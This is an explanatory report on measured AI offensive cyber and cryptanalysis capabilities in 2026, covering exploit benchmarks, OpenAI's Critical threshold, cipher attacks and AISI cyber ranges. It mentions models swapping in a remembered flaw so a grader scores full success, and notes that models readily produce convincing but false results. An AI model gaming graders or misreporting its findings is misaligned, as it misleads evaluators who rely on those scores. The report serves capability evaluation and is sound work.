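| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.7% | Not given | Wang and colleagues, May 2026 |
| GPT-5.5 | 13.4% | Not given | Wang and colleagues, May 2026 |
| Mythos Preview | 17.5% | Not given | Wang and colleagues, May 2026 |
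| Claude Opus 5 | 22.0% | 70% | OpenAI, September 2026 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 28.4% | Not given | OpenAI, September 2026 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 30.3% | 78.5% | OpenAI, September 2026 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 30.4% | Not given | OpenAI, September 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.4% | 100% | OpenAI, September 2026 |

The upper and lower halves of the table aren't strictly comparable, because OpenAI used a revised ExploitGym with 869 flaws and ran its own two models without a time limit. Settings like these affect scores a good deal. GPT-5.5 scored 13.4% in the original paper, but in June TestingCatalog, a trade news site, reported 25.95% for the same model and 39.5% for a version that OpenAI offers to verified defenders. More generous conditions could explain some of the rise from Mythos Preview to Astra, but not the rise from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, since both of those models ran under the same two-hour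 limit.

Anthropic's descriptions of its models also suggest uneven progress. Anthropic rates Mythos 5 far above Claude Opus 4.8 at developing exploits but only modestly above Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.1 meets or exceeds Mythos 5 across the company's internal cyber tests. Opus 5, which Anthropic didn't train specifically for cyber work, improved on Opus 4.8 at finding flaws but remained well behind Mythos 5 at exploiting them. General gains in ability seem to help a model more with finding flaws than with exploiting them.

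Newer models are already out, including GPT-6.2 Astra, Google's Gemini 4 and Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, which vetted security teams can apply to use. September's scores should therefore count as a minimum for what AI could do by the end of 2026.

### Contamination by published flaws

OpenAI itself doubts the 100% score on ExploitBench. Every flaw in the benchmark is public, as are write-ups of how people exploited some of them. This material may have been in the model's training data, a problem testers call contamination. If so, the score reflects both skill and memorization.

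ExploitBench uses random numbers and shuffled memory to prevent a model from simply replaying an old exploit, but the model can still recall other flaws in the same outdated copy of V8. In one task, OpenAI gave Astra a flaw from 2023. Astra failed to exploit it, then recalled a different published flaw, from 2024, and used that to take over the program. The grader counted this as full success because it checks whether the model's code ran, not which flaw let it run. Mythos Preview had built its unusually reliable exploit for the 2023 flaw, so a perfect score can include a task on which an older model did better.

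The judge in ExploitGym checks for such substitutions, and it found many. Mythos Preview retrieved the hidden string 226 times and used the intended flaw in 157 of those cases. GPT-5.5 retrieved it 210 times and used the intended flaw in 120. Wang and colleagues read some of the records and found that the model had usually noticed a more useful flaw near the one it was studying. Occasionally it had decided that the intended flaw was a dead end and searched elsewhere in the program. Finding a new flaw is arguably more impressive than using the intended one, but remembering a known flaw is less impressive, and the totals don't show how often each happened.

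To avoid this problem, OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious V8 flaws that became public between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended. Astra scored 39.0%, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 5.5%, or 11.5% with a looser limit on turns.

The drop from 100% to 39.0% should not be attributed to memory alone, because the tests differ in other ways. The new test gives no credit for partial progress and includes official releases of Chrome as well as V8 alone. OpenAI also warns that some of the 20 flaws may not allow a takeover at all. The scoring seems to differ too. ExploitBench counts the best of five attempts, whereas 39.0% and 5.5% are presumably averages over several attempts, since neither is a whole number of flaws out of 20. Astra's lead over Sol is more informative than either model's score. Astra scored more than three times as high as even Sol's better result, on flaws that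 neither model should have seen before. It also found and used two zero-days during the test, which OpenAI is reporting to the software's maintainers.

### Real systems with no planted flaw

In all the V8 tests, somebody tells the model which flaw to work on, which is help the criminals didn't have with the gateway. *FrontierCyber* describes a test without that help, run by Irregular, the testing company whose scheme of attack skills appeared earlier. Irregular sets up real phones, routers, databases and other software, and gives the model a starting point and a goal, such as reading a protected file on a phone, starting from an app with no special permissions. Irregular doesn't plant a flaw or suggest where to look, and when it uses the latest version of a product, it doesn't know whether any route to the goal exists. Some challenges use older versions with known flaws, but the model still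 has to work out its own way in.

This makes difficulty hard to grade. Someone who writes a puzzle knows how many steps the solution takes, but Irregular has to predict the number. Before running any model, Irregular scores each challenge on features such as the programming language, how readable the code is, how closely other researchers have examined it, how many steps an attack would probably take and how strong the defences are. It uses the scores to sort the challenges into Easy, Medium, Hard and Elite, and later compares its predictions with what the models achieved.

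It also gives separate credit for partial progress, sometimes using hidden markers to detect it. A phone's web browser has no legitimate way to get the names of other installed apps, so Irregular installs an app with a unique name. If that name appears in the model's reasoning during an attack through the browser, the model has almost certainly got past one of the browser's limits, even if it never reaches the goal.

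Real products change, and a secret flaw gets easier to exploit once somebody publishes it, so Irregular compares models only on the same frozen version of the test, at the same time. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol this way.

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite (7 challenges) | 0% | 0% |
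| All 226 challenges | 34 solved (15%) | 86 solved (38%) |

Astra's successes included new flaws in a widely used database, a browser's JavaScript engine and an up-to-date phone. OpenAI says one of the flaws would let a stranger read and change any data in a popular cloud database system. Irregular estimates that each success cost about a third as much as one of Sol's, assuming both models had the same price per token.

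Oddly, success in the table doesn't fall steadily as predicted difficulty rises. Astra did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones. Sol's results were almost flat and, if anything, rose slightly from Easy to Hard.

Chance could explain some of this, since Irregular doesn't say how many challenges are in each of the three lower bands and warns that any single prediction may be wrong. But Sol's flat results across three bands suggest a more general problem. The predictions are based mostly on things that make work hard for people. Unreadable code tires people out, and researchers who have studied a program for a long time have probably already found its easy flaws. These obstacles may matter little to an AI that can read a whole program in minutes. Lee and Brumley saw experienced exploit researchers err in the same direction, in several cases predicting that a flaw would allow much less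 control than Mythos Preview went on to get from it.

The ratings carry some information, since neither Astra nor Sol solved any of the seven Elite challenges. If Astra's true success rate there were 39%, as it was on Hard challenges, it would fail all seven only about 3% of the time, assuming the challenges are independent. Sol's failures are much weaker evidence, because at its Hard rate of 17% it would fail all seven more than a quarter of the time.

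### Uneven progress across skills

Irregular also gave both models a set of 22 shorter exercises, which it calls Atomic Challenges, in three areas. These are the average success rates:

| Skill | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated attacks on networks | 94% | 100% |
| Finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
| Evasion | 51% | 52% |

Astra solved 20 of the 22 exercises at least once. It never failed in the other two areas, so the two it didn't solve must be evasion exercises.

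The evasion result counts against the idea that cyber skills all rise together. Between these two models, success on FrontierCyber more than doubled, but the evasion score barely changed despite having plenty of room to rise. The two scores of 100% can't measure how far Astra's skill in those areas exceeds the tests. The evidence is still thin, because a set of 22 exercises can't include many on evasion. If half of those are easy for both models and half are too hard for both, the average would stay near 50% even if skill improved a lot.

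Flat scores can also rise quickly. Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* reports that models scored near zero on the hardest of its shorter exercises until mid-2025, then reached roughly 60% by late autumn. Irregular credits better reasoning, training data and tools around the models. If evasion scores rose the same way, a result from September 2026 would give little warning.

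There is almost nothing to check the evasion figure against. Lee and Brumley leave evasion out of ExploitBench, along with the work of making an exploit reliable on machines that differ from the test machine. Irregular lists alerts and monitoring as possible future extensions to FrontierCyber. David Slater, a co-founder of Armadin, which uses AI agents to test defences, made a broader complaint in Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026). Slater's agents had beaten every public cyber benchmark within four weeks, but Slater thought testers were "very far away" from measuring whether an AI could do something dangerous in a real environment.

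Long attacks require planning as well as individual skills, and Irregular had earlier identified weak planning as a common reason AI systems fail. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* describes a test of planning. Each scenario is built on an attack tree, which maps the possible routes to a goal and what each step requires before it can work. A model has to choose a route, carry information from one stage to the next and recover when something fails.

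Astra completed 9 of the 10 scenarios at least once, with an average success rate of 59%, compared with 6 scenarios and 27% for Sol. This is clear progress in planning, but Astra is still unreliable. It fails about two attempts in five, which matters most when the attack is on a single, closely monitored target.

### OpenAI's "Critical" threshold

OpenAI's safety rules, the Preparedness Framework, define a level of cyber skill called Critical. A model reaches it by meeting either of two conditions:

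- It can find zero-days and build working exploits for them, at every level of severity, in many hardened critical systems and without human help.
- Given only a broad goal, it can devise and carry out a new strategy for a complete attack on hardened targets.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out this level for Astra. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that by 1 September the company had decided that Astra met the threshold, the first of its models to do so. OpenAI's explanation of the decision closely follows the first condition, and the published evidence is also mainly about that condition. CyScenarioBench comes nearest to the second, but Irregular doesn't describe the benchmark's targets as hardened.

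OpenAI relied on the benchmarks and on tests that its own security experts supervised. The experts picked widely used products that were hard to attack, including a browser and an operating system. They gave Astra the source code, ordinary research tools, web access and a goal, and let it run up to 64 helper copies of itself at its highest effort setting. They could step in for safety and to confirm results, but weren't allowed to suggest ideas or warn the model off dead ends.

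After 29 hours, Astra had a chain of exploits that escaped the browser's sandbox and let it run commands on the computer. The experts then found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the protections in the public version. They asked Astra to adapt its attack to the public version, which took another 12 hours. On the operating system, Astra went from an ordinary user's rights to full control within 12 hours. All of these attacks relied on previously unknown flaws.

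Irregular, however, saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Several differences in targets and settings could explain why the two findings seem to conflict. Irregular ran its tests without access to the public internet and doesn't say how much computing effort it allowed. Astra did break into a browser's JavaScript engine there, but Irregular had disabled the browser's content sandbox. In normal use, an attacker would need a second exploit to escape that sandbox, and Astra supplied such an exploit in OpenAI's test. Irregular's targets also include physical phones, whose makers don't usually share their source code.

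OpenAI's result is the stronger evidence of what Astra can do at its best, because one confirmed break into the official release of a hardened browser shows that it's possible. Irregular's result is better evidence of how often to expect this, since it comes from an outside company and covers far more targets. Together, they suggest that Astra can defeat some hardened systems when it has the source code and a large budget, but can't yet do so routinely.

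The first condition, though, requires success in "many" hardened systems, and OpenAI gives details of only two. It supports these examples with a test called Sandbox Bench, in which Astra broke 10 of 22 pieces of software and Sol broke one. All but one of the flaws in that test were zero-days. But OpenAI stresses that it doesn't depend on this software for its own security and keeps further barriers behind it, so the software isn't the kind of hardened critical system that the condition describes. The decision therefore goes somewhat beyond the published evidence as a claim about breadth, though it is easy to defend as a precaution. The designation obliged OpenAI to add safeguards, and the company delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it built them.

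OpenAI withholds the names of the products and most of the details because some users may not have installed the patches, so outsiders can't tell whether the browser in its tests was easier or harder than Irregular's Elite challenges. OpenAI also doesn't report how long people would need to attack either target. The tests had no team of specialists working on the same system with the same tools, so it's unclear whether twelve hours is fast for an attack on a hardened operating system.

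### When the source code is hidden

Source code is the version of a program that people write and read, with meaningful names and often comments. The models had the source code in ExploitBench, ExploitGym, Sandbox Bench and OpenAI's tests with experts. Many real attackers, like the criminals in the water company example, have only the compiled program. Models learn from enormous amounts of published source code, so it is reasonable to expect them to do worse without it.

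SRE-Bench tests the first half of this problem, understanding a compiled program. It contains 262 files compiled from 19 privately developed programs, including network software and firmware, the built-in software that runs devices. Some files use techniques meant to hinder analysis. To solve a file, a model must meet six objectives. Astra solved 88.0% of the files on the first attempt and 99.2% within four, compared with 55.9% and 68.7% for Sol.

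The programs were private, so memorization can't explain these scores. The 262 files come from only 19 programs and must often share the same logic, so the sample is smaller than it looks. Even so, a model that solves nearly all of them doesn't need source code to work out what a program does.

Opus 5 scored only 12.5% on the same test, although it had reached 70% on ExploitBench. The low score could reflect Anthropic's safeguards more than the model's ability. The safeguards specifically allow Opus 5 to look for flaws in source code, but they may have blocked some of the work on compiled programs. If they didn't, the gap would mean that skill with source code carries over badly to compiled programs in some models.

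After working out what a program does, an attacker still has to find and exploit a flaw in it, which SRE-Bench doesn't cover. In the best example of this, Astra reverse engineered parts of the software on one of Irregular's phones and found a flaw that let an app with permission to read text messages also change or delete them. It then used the flaw to alter the message that Irregular had chosen as the target. Astra completed the whole attack on a current device, working from compiled code, but the attack was fairly limited because the app could already read the messages.

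Irregular's published results don't separate challenges that came with source code from those that didn't. Comparing the two groups would be the most direct way to measure how much the lack of source code matters. The results also provide little evidence about industrial equipment such as pump controllers. FrontierCyber includes phones and routers but not yet embedded systems, the small computers inside other machines, which Irregular says it will add later.

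## Cryptanalysis as a test of reach into a new field

The flaws in ExploitGym and FrontierCyber are mistakes that people made while writing software. Cryptanalysts exploit such mistakes too. The criminals who decrypted the water company's backups used one in the backup software. But attacking the cipher itself, a mathematical design, is harder. Its designers publish it in full and invite other experts to attack it, usually for years before anyone relies on it. Breaking it requires finding a pattern that all of those experts missed.

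Cryptanalysis is therefore a good test of how far AI's cyber skills extend. In February 2026 the International AI Safety Report, an expert review backed by about 30 countries, said AI lacked the precise numerical reasoning needed to break encryption. Models were already finding flaws in software, so their skill with code did not seem to extend to breaking ciphers.

### The attack on HAWK

HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a method for proving who sent a message or published a program. Its designers entered it in a NIST competition for schemes that would remain secure against quantum computers, which could break most of today's signatures if built large enough. HAWK had survived two rounds of expert review over two years. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* reported that Claude Mythos Preview had taken 60 hours and about $100,000 to find a much faster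 attack on it.

HAWK is based on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Its public key is a disguised description of a lattice, and an attacker has to work out how the disguised version matches the original. Earlier researchers had proved that a certain kind of symmetry in the lattice would help an attacker who could find it efficiently, but they hadn't settled whether HAWK's lattice had one that could be found that way. Mythos Preview found one and used it to speed up the search for the secret key.

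Anthropic describes the result as cutting HAWK's key strength in half. Cryptographers say a key has 64 bits of strength if the best known attack takes about 2⁶⁴ steps. Each extra bit doubles the work, so halving the number of bits reduces the work to its square root. For HAWK-256, the smallest version, the expected work fell from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸. A computer performing a billion steps a second would need about 585 years for 2⁶⁴ steps and less than five minutes for 2³⁸.

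The cryptographer Matthew Green writes in *some notes about anthropics new results* (Cryptography Engineering, 2026) that the attack code takes a few hours on a weakened version of HAWK that the designers had provided as a challenge. Larger HAWK keys are still impractical to attack, because even the square root of an enormous number of steps can be enormous. Doubling the key size would restore the lost security but sacrifice some of the efficiency that was HAWK's main attraction. PostQuantum.com reported that the designers withdrew HAWK the day after Anthropic's announcement.

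The one Anthropic researcher who ran the project had a background in theoretical computer science but wasn't an expert on lattices, and mostly gave advice on project management, such as how to keep track of ideas. Several copies of the model worked in parallel. One copy rejected the key idea as infeasible, a second found a way to make it work, and the two exchanged messages until they agreed.

Green says the attack involves no fundamentally new mathematics and applies well-known tools more thoroughly than anyone had before. The model may therefore have succeeded as much through persistence as through insight. It found something the reviewers had missed, but it's unclear how many hours they had spent looking, and Green thinks too few people have studied the mathematical problems behind schemes like this one.

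The attack doesn't strictly contradict the February statement, since HAWK signs messages rather than encrypting them and nobody had deployed it. But the reason given in February now looks weak, because Mythos Preview could write programs in Python and in Sage, a mathematics package, and so could use ordinary software for the exact arithmetic.

### Shortened versions of established ciphers

Anthropic's other main result in July concerned the standard cipher AES. The 128-bit version scrambles its input in 10 rounds, and researchers study shorter versions to learn how much safety margin the full cipher has. Mythos Preview improved the best attack of one type on a seven-round version. One stage of the earlier attack had to try 256 possible values of an unknown quantity. The model devised a mathematical fingerprint that is the same whichever value is correct, so the attack no longer has to guess.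 The fingerprint takes extra work to compute, but with some further savings the new attack is 200 to 800 times faster than the earlier one.

The attack is still far from practical. An attacker would first need the victim to encrypt 2¹⁰⁵ messages of the attacker's choice. At a billion messages a second, that would take about 90,000 times the age of the universe. Green calls the result a modest improvement on work from 2013 and isn't sure the speed-up is real, since nobody can run the attack to check.

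People contributed very little to the idea. A researcher built the scaffold and asked for a better attack, but Claude at first treated the problem as hopeless. After some prompting, it improved its approach, and the researcher directed it to the seven-round version. Over the next three days, the researcher sent three substantive messages, all telling it to keep going and aim higher. Checking the result took much more human effort. Claude found and refined the attack in about a week, but two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct.

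A third attack is easier to trust because it runs from start to finish. It targets a 13-round version of LEA, a cipher for low-power devices that normally has 24 rounds. The best published attack needed 2⁹⁸ pairs of messages, but Anthropic says that Mythos Preview's needs fewer than 2³⁰ and takes under an hour on a desktop computer. Anthropic was still working out the details in July. The model's gains on some other algorithms, including the Salsa20 cipher, were less than tenfold.

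### The origin of the elliptic-curve seeds

In October an internal Claude model solved a historical puzzle about the origin of a set of elliptic curves that NIST adopted in 2000 and that many secure internet connections rely on. Each curve comes from a "seed", an arbitrary number that a fixed procedure turns into part of the curve's definition. The US National Security Agency (NSA) supplied the seeds without explaining them, and some people suspected it had chosen them to create a secret weakness. Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) recounts the best available story, in which an NSA employee, Jerry Solinas, made the seeds from a joke about getting a pay rise.

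An Anthropic employee asked the model where the seeds came from, without giving hints, according to Infobae's *Un modelo de Claude resolvió en 30 minutos un misterio* (2026). The model set aside the joke and guessed that the NSA had used an ordinary 1990s random number generator. It wrote a program to compare 34 combinations of such generators with the published seeds. In several seeds, certain bits were always zero, which is typical of a generator called lrand48. For other seeds, the model used a standard lattice method to reconstruct the generator's internal state, then ran the generator backwards to its starting value. In less than half an hour, it had recovered ten starting values, all clock times between May 1997 and April 1998.

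Filippo Valsorda, who had offered a reward for the solution three years earlier, confirmed the answer in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* (2026) by writing a separate program that follows the same procedure. The procedure gives about twice as many valid seeds as NIST published, and nobody has found the rule that excluded the rest. Infobae reports that Anthropic also couldn't explain the seed of another curve, B-163, or the origin of four curves' base points, which are separate from the seeds.

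The result came from a search and involved no new mathematics or weakness in the curves. People could have done it years ago. A year has only about 31.5 million seconds, so anyone who had guessed the right generator could have tried every possible starting time. The model contributed by treating the accepted explanation as possibly wrong, choosing a better guess and testing it quickly.

### RSA records and forged signatures

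RSA, an older system for encryption and signatures, is secure only if nobody can split a very large number into its two prime factors. Researchers measure progress by factoring published challenge numbers.

| Number | Size | Factored | Computing used | AI's part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSA-250 | 829 bits | 2020 | 2,700 years on one processor core | None reported |
| RSA-260 | 862 bits | September 2026 | About 4,900 days on one graphics chip | Devin coding agents |
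| RSA-896 | 896 bits | September 2026 | About 10 days on thousands of chips | Claude |

The 2020 figures come from *New record set for cryptographic challenge* (2020). Eric Lu of Cognition, the company behind Devin, factored RSA-260 for the equivalent of about $414,000, according to Root.cz's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti*. AI agents helped Lu move a known algorithm onto graphics chips, adjust its settings and organise the computation. Lu estimates that this made the most expensive stage about ten times cheaper, and says it isn't a new mathematical attack. Anthropic's Steve Weis then factored RSA-896 with Claude's help, according to The Straits Times' *AI encryption scare ebbs, but new security fears emerge*. Both records seem to be the result of engineering and computing power.

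They are also far from the 2,048-bit keys in common use. John D. Cook's *New RSA number factored* estimates the strength of an 862-bit key at 74 bits. *RSA-2048 被破解了嗎* (路老闆, 2026) cites NIST guidance that puts a 2,048-bit key at about 112 bits. The extra 38 bits mean about 275 billion times as much work. At Lu's prices, that would cost roughly a thousand times what the world economy produces in a year.

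Google DeepMind's work on 1024-bit RSA contains more new ideas, but it followed an important human discovery. In September 2026, researchers from the University of California San Diego and the French institute Inria showed how to forge RSA signatures without factoring the key. The attacker needs temporary access to a device that applies the secret key to any number it receives. For a 1024-bit key, the attack took the equivalent of 1,380 years on one processor core, compared with at least 500,000 years for factoring, according to Xakep's *Новая атака снижает стойкость RSA и не требует факторизации* (2026). The researchers wrote all their code without AI, but one of them, Nadia Heninger, said that AI tools would almost certainly reduce the resources needed.

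Most RSA signature formats add fixed data, called padding, to a message before signing it. The September team considered its attack impractical against the common formats. In November, DeepMind announced that its AI agents had found a way around one form of padding. If an attacker controls at least about half of the signed block, the padding no longer makes forgery harder. The Russian-language article *Устаревшее шифрование раскрыто за секунды* (2026) reports that this improved the best known attack on 1024-bit keys by a factor of 1,600. In a test on a problem that researchers had already solved, processor time fell only 3.5-fold. The agents also improved a method for factoring many keys together, which reduced the work needed for each additional 1024-bit key by a factor of about 30.

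The algorithms are new, but specialists supervised the agents, and DeepMind worked with researchers from the same two institutions as the September team. That makes it hard to separate the agents' contribution from the human experts'. Neither result threatens keys of 2,048 bits or more.

### The mathematics behind the new standards

Anthropic published the most original mathematics on 30 November, in four papers on lattices. An internal Claude research model produced the findings, according to MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration*. The main paper gives a quantum algorithm for some of the problems behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two of NIST's standards for encryption and signatures meant to resist quantum computers. Ryan (2026) notes in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that Chrome, Safari, Signal and iMessage already use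 or support ML-KEM.

The algorithm belongs to a class in which the number of steps grows much more slowly as the lattice gets larger. If the best attack on a lattice of size n takes 2ⁿ steps, doubling n from 1,024 to 2,048 raises the number of steps from 2¹⁰²⁴ to 2²⁰⁴⁸. In a simple example from the slower-growing class, the number of steps is n raised to the power of its base-2 logarithm, and the same doubling raises it only from 2¹⁰⁰ to 2¹²¹.

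The real algorithm has far more overhead than this example, and at practical sizes that overhead outweighs its advantage. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of 21 independent cryptographers, estimated in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that attacking the smallest versions of the two standards this way would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, vastly more than the best existing attacks need. The standards also keep n at 256 and gain strength by using more components, so they don't grow in the way that would help the new algorithm most. CIRG expects improvements soon but doesn't know whether they will ever make the standards easier to break.

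The lattice attack comes closer to new theory than the HAWK attack does, but it is harder to confirm. Anyone can run the HAWK code and see whether it recovers a key. Keegan Ryan, an engineer at the security company Trail of Bits, pointed out that the machines needed for the lattice attack don't exist yet (The Free Press Journal, *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption*).

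### Fast entry, but an unknown failure rate

Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June, four months after the International AI Safety Report's statement. By the end of November, AI had contributed original results on several kinds of cryptographic problem. Anthropic says that a year before the July results, language models couldn't break even the most basic ciphers. AI can therefore enter a new field within months, at least where the work is mathematics and programming and a computer can test many of the ideas.

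Some of the apparent speed may come from people trying harder. Claude made no progress on AES until a researcher insisted that it look for something new, and each of the two main July results cost about $100,000. A cheap test in which the model gave up early would have shown no ability. The February statement may therefore have understated what models could already do, as well as how much they would improve.

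The published results don't show how often AI fails. If Anthropic had made two attempts at $100,000 each and both had worked, its success rate would be 100%. If it had made 40 and published only the two that worked, the rate would be 5% and each success would have cost $2 million. Green says that models are much better at producing misleading results that look real than at producing real ones. Sorting them costs money and takes experts' time, which is scarce.

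CIRG has asked AI companies to report what they tried, which systems resisted and how much effort they spent on each. Anthropic has disclosed some of this, including that it found no better attack on mainstream lattice systems using ordinary computers. It also helped build CryptanalysisBench, a collection of ciphers on which outsiders can test models. Because the set of ciphers is fixed, testers can count a model's failures, which they can't do from a list of discoveries chosen by the developer.

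The results also don't show that AI is better than the best cryptanalysts. People found an attack that completely broke SIKE, an earlier candidate in NIST's search for quantum-resistant standards, in an hour on a laptop, which was a more severe break than HAWK's. People also had the idea that made RSA forgery take less computation than factoring. On the published evidence, AI can do original research in the field and is sometimes much faster than specialists, but its successes depend heavily on tools and ideas that people had already developed.

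That evidence may also be incomplete in the other direction. 路老闆 reports that on 2 December the NSA said leading AI companies had told the government about findings that affect the security of some current encryption systems. The NSA didn't name the systems. American agencies said in a joint statement that the advances posed no immediate and comprehensive threat. The next day, Google announced that from March 2027 Chrome would stop trusting website certificates from issuers whose keys use P-256, one of the NIST elliptic curves. Google didn't say whether its decision was connected to the NSA's announcement.

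## Attacks on simulated networks

In the tests of exploits and ciphers, a model worked on one target and could keep trying until an attempt worked. Breaking into a company's network means solving a long series of such problems, each depending on the last. At the water company, for example, the criminals needed what they found on the file server to get into the engineers' workstations. They could see only part of the network at any time, and a mistake could have lost them the access they already had.

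A cyber range tests whether a model can combine the stages of an attack. AISI has experts build its ranges as networks of machines, services and vulnerabilities. In the earlier ranges, these form a chain from first access to final goal. The model starts with a connection to the network, so it skips the weeks that the criminals spent on the gateway. It has to explore the network, decide which machines are worth attacking, keep track of what it has found and recover when an attempt fails.

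A model is much more likely to complete a long attack if it can recover from failed steps. Suppose an attack has 32 steps and a model gets each one right 95% of the time. If any failure ends the attack, the model will finish 19% of its attacks. If it can notice a failure and retry that step once, with the same odds, it will finish 92%.

The same arithmetic can make progress look sudden, because a range can go from unsolved to often solved when success on single steps rises by a few percentage points. If failed steps can't be retried, a model that succeeds at 90% of steps would finish about 3% of its attacks, and one that succeeds at 98% would finish 52%.

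### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

AISI's range The Last Ones simulates a 32-step attack on a company's office network, from reconnaissance to full control. AISI has given two estimates of how long an expert would need to complete it, 14 hours and 20 hours. A companion range, Cooling Tower, simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system.

In *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, Folkerts, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested seven models, dating from August 2024 to February 2026, on the two ranges. Each doubling of computing effort improved performance by roughly the same amount, and the improvement hadn't levelled off at the largest amount they tried.

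Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to finish either range. AISI reported its results in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, and the following month reported on GPT-5.5 and a later version of Mythos Preview.

| Model | AISI's account | The Last Ones: full completions | The Last Ones: average steps | Cooling Tower: full completions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April 2026 | None | 16 of 32 | None |
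| Mythos Preview, first version | April 2026 | 3 of 10 | 22 of 32 | None |
| GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | 3 of 10 | Not given | None reported |
| Mythos Preview, later version | May 2026 | 6 of 10 | Not given | 3 of 10 |

Ten attempts are too few to measure a success rate precisely. If both versions of Mythos Preview had a 45% chance of success on each attempt at The Last Ones, their scores out of ten would still differ by three or more in about a quarter of such comparisons. The later version's completions of Cooling Tower, which no earlier model had finished, are better evidence that it had improved. AISI also stopped each attempt at 100 million tokens, and Mythos Preview was still making progress at that point.

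The number of steps in a range is a poor guide to its difficulty, because steps can vary in size as much as puzzles do. The seven-step range remained unsolved for longer than the 32-step one.

Neither network had active defenders or defensive tools, and models faced no penalty for actions that would have set off alarms in a real company. AISI therefore concluded in April only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself once it had access to them. It also warned that simulated networks without defences would soon be too easy to show differences between the best models.

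### A hardened network with no planted route

AISI later built a series of harder ranges, the hardest of which is Zero Energy. It took five months to design, build and secure, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test*. SpecterOps, an American security company, helped build it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises British organisations on security, helped review its security design.

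Zero Energy simulates the computers of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* describes three administrative domains, for corporate work, network management, and research. Each has its own accounts and administrators, so an intruder who takes over one doesn't automatically control the others. The company's administrator uses a dedicated workstation, the machines sign or encrypt the traffic between them, and their security software blocks some attacks automatically.

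The model begins on an attacker's computer connected to the network, with no user name or password for any of the domains. Its goal is to take control of the Windows machines in the research domain by recovering a scrambled form of the chief administrator's password. AISI told the models only this goal. AISI had not planted a route to it, so nobody knew at the start whether one existed.

AISI expected the range to outlast every model released in 2026. Instead, it reported on 1 December that two OpenAI models had solved it.

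| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

An unrelated fault in the computing infrastructure cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra, as Mathur explains in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens. Its fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

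Twelve successes in a row are fairly strong evidence that GPT-6.2 Astra is reliable, at least on this one network. If its true success rate were below about 78%, it would have had less than a one-in-twenty chance of succeeding all twelve times. This result is a big change from Mythos Preview, whose later version still failed four times in ten on an easier range.

Sol failed at Zero Energy even though it had scored 94% on Irregular's short exercises in attacking simulated networks. A model can evidently be very good at separate network attacks and still be far from reliably attacking a hardened network. But Zero Energy has a single goal, so Sol's score of zero doesn't show how close it came. As in the 32-step example, a moderate improvement in single steps could account for much of the jump from never succeeding to always succeeding.

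The models also worked in ways AISI hadn't seen in its earlier ranges. They "formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them" (AISI's technical report, quoted by Help Net Security), combined what they learned on different systems, and wrote or repaired their own tools. They used knowledge of cryptography and of the internals of network protocols and operating systems. The earlier ranges had planted flaws to find, though, so models had less reason to do original research there.

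### How much the test conditions helped

In Zero Energy, AISI meant the models to break into the company's outward-facing machines before they could reach anything inside. But a misconfigured router let the models make their traffic look internal and contact the protected servers directly, though they still had no password. AISI compares this with "assumed compromise", an exercise in which testers start from inside the network. Zero Energy is therefore weak evidence about whether Astra could enter such a network from outside.

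The error also prevents a fair comparison with human experts. According to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*, the NCSC's review of the design found no complete route to the goal. But the network that Astra attacked had a hole that wasn't in the design, so the result doesn't show that Astra found something the reviewers had missed. Still, AISI's own checks had missed the hole, and real networks have holes like it. AISI plans to strengthen the isolation between parts of the network and then test models from two starting points, one outside and one inside.

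AISI also had to turn off a group of Windows protections that didn't work well on a simulated network. One of them, Credential Guard, keeps login secrets in a separate area of memory that intruders can't easily reach. Intruders often use stolen login secrets to move between Windows machines, so turning it off could have made the attack much easier. Standard defences had made a large difference in ExploitGym, but only a rerun with Credential Guard on would show how much its absence mattered here.

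The machines were missing security updates from September onwards, but this probably mattered less. AISI gave the models no internet access, so they couldn't look up newly published flaws, and GPT-6 Astra's training data ended before the summer. GPT-6.2 Astra may have known about some later flaws, but GPT-6 Astra also solved the range every time.

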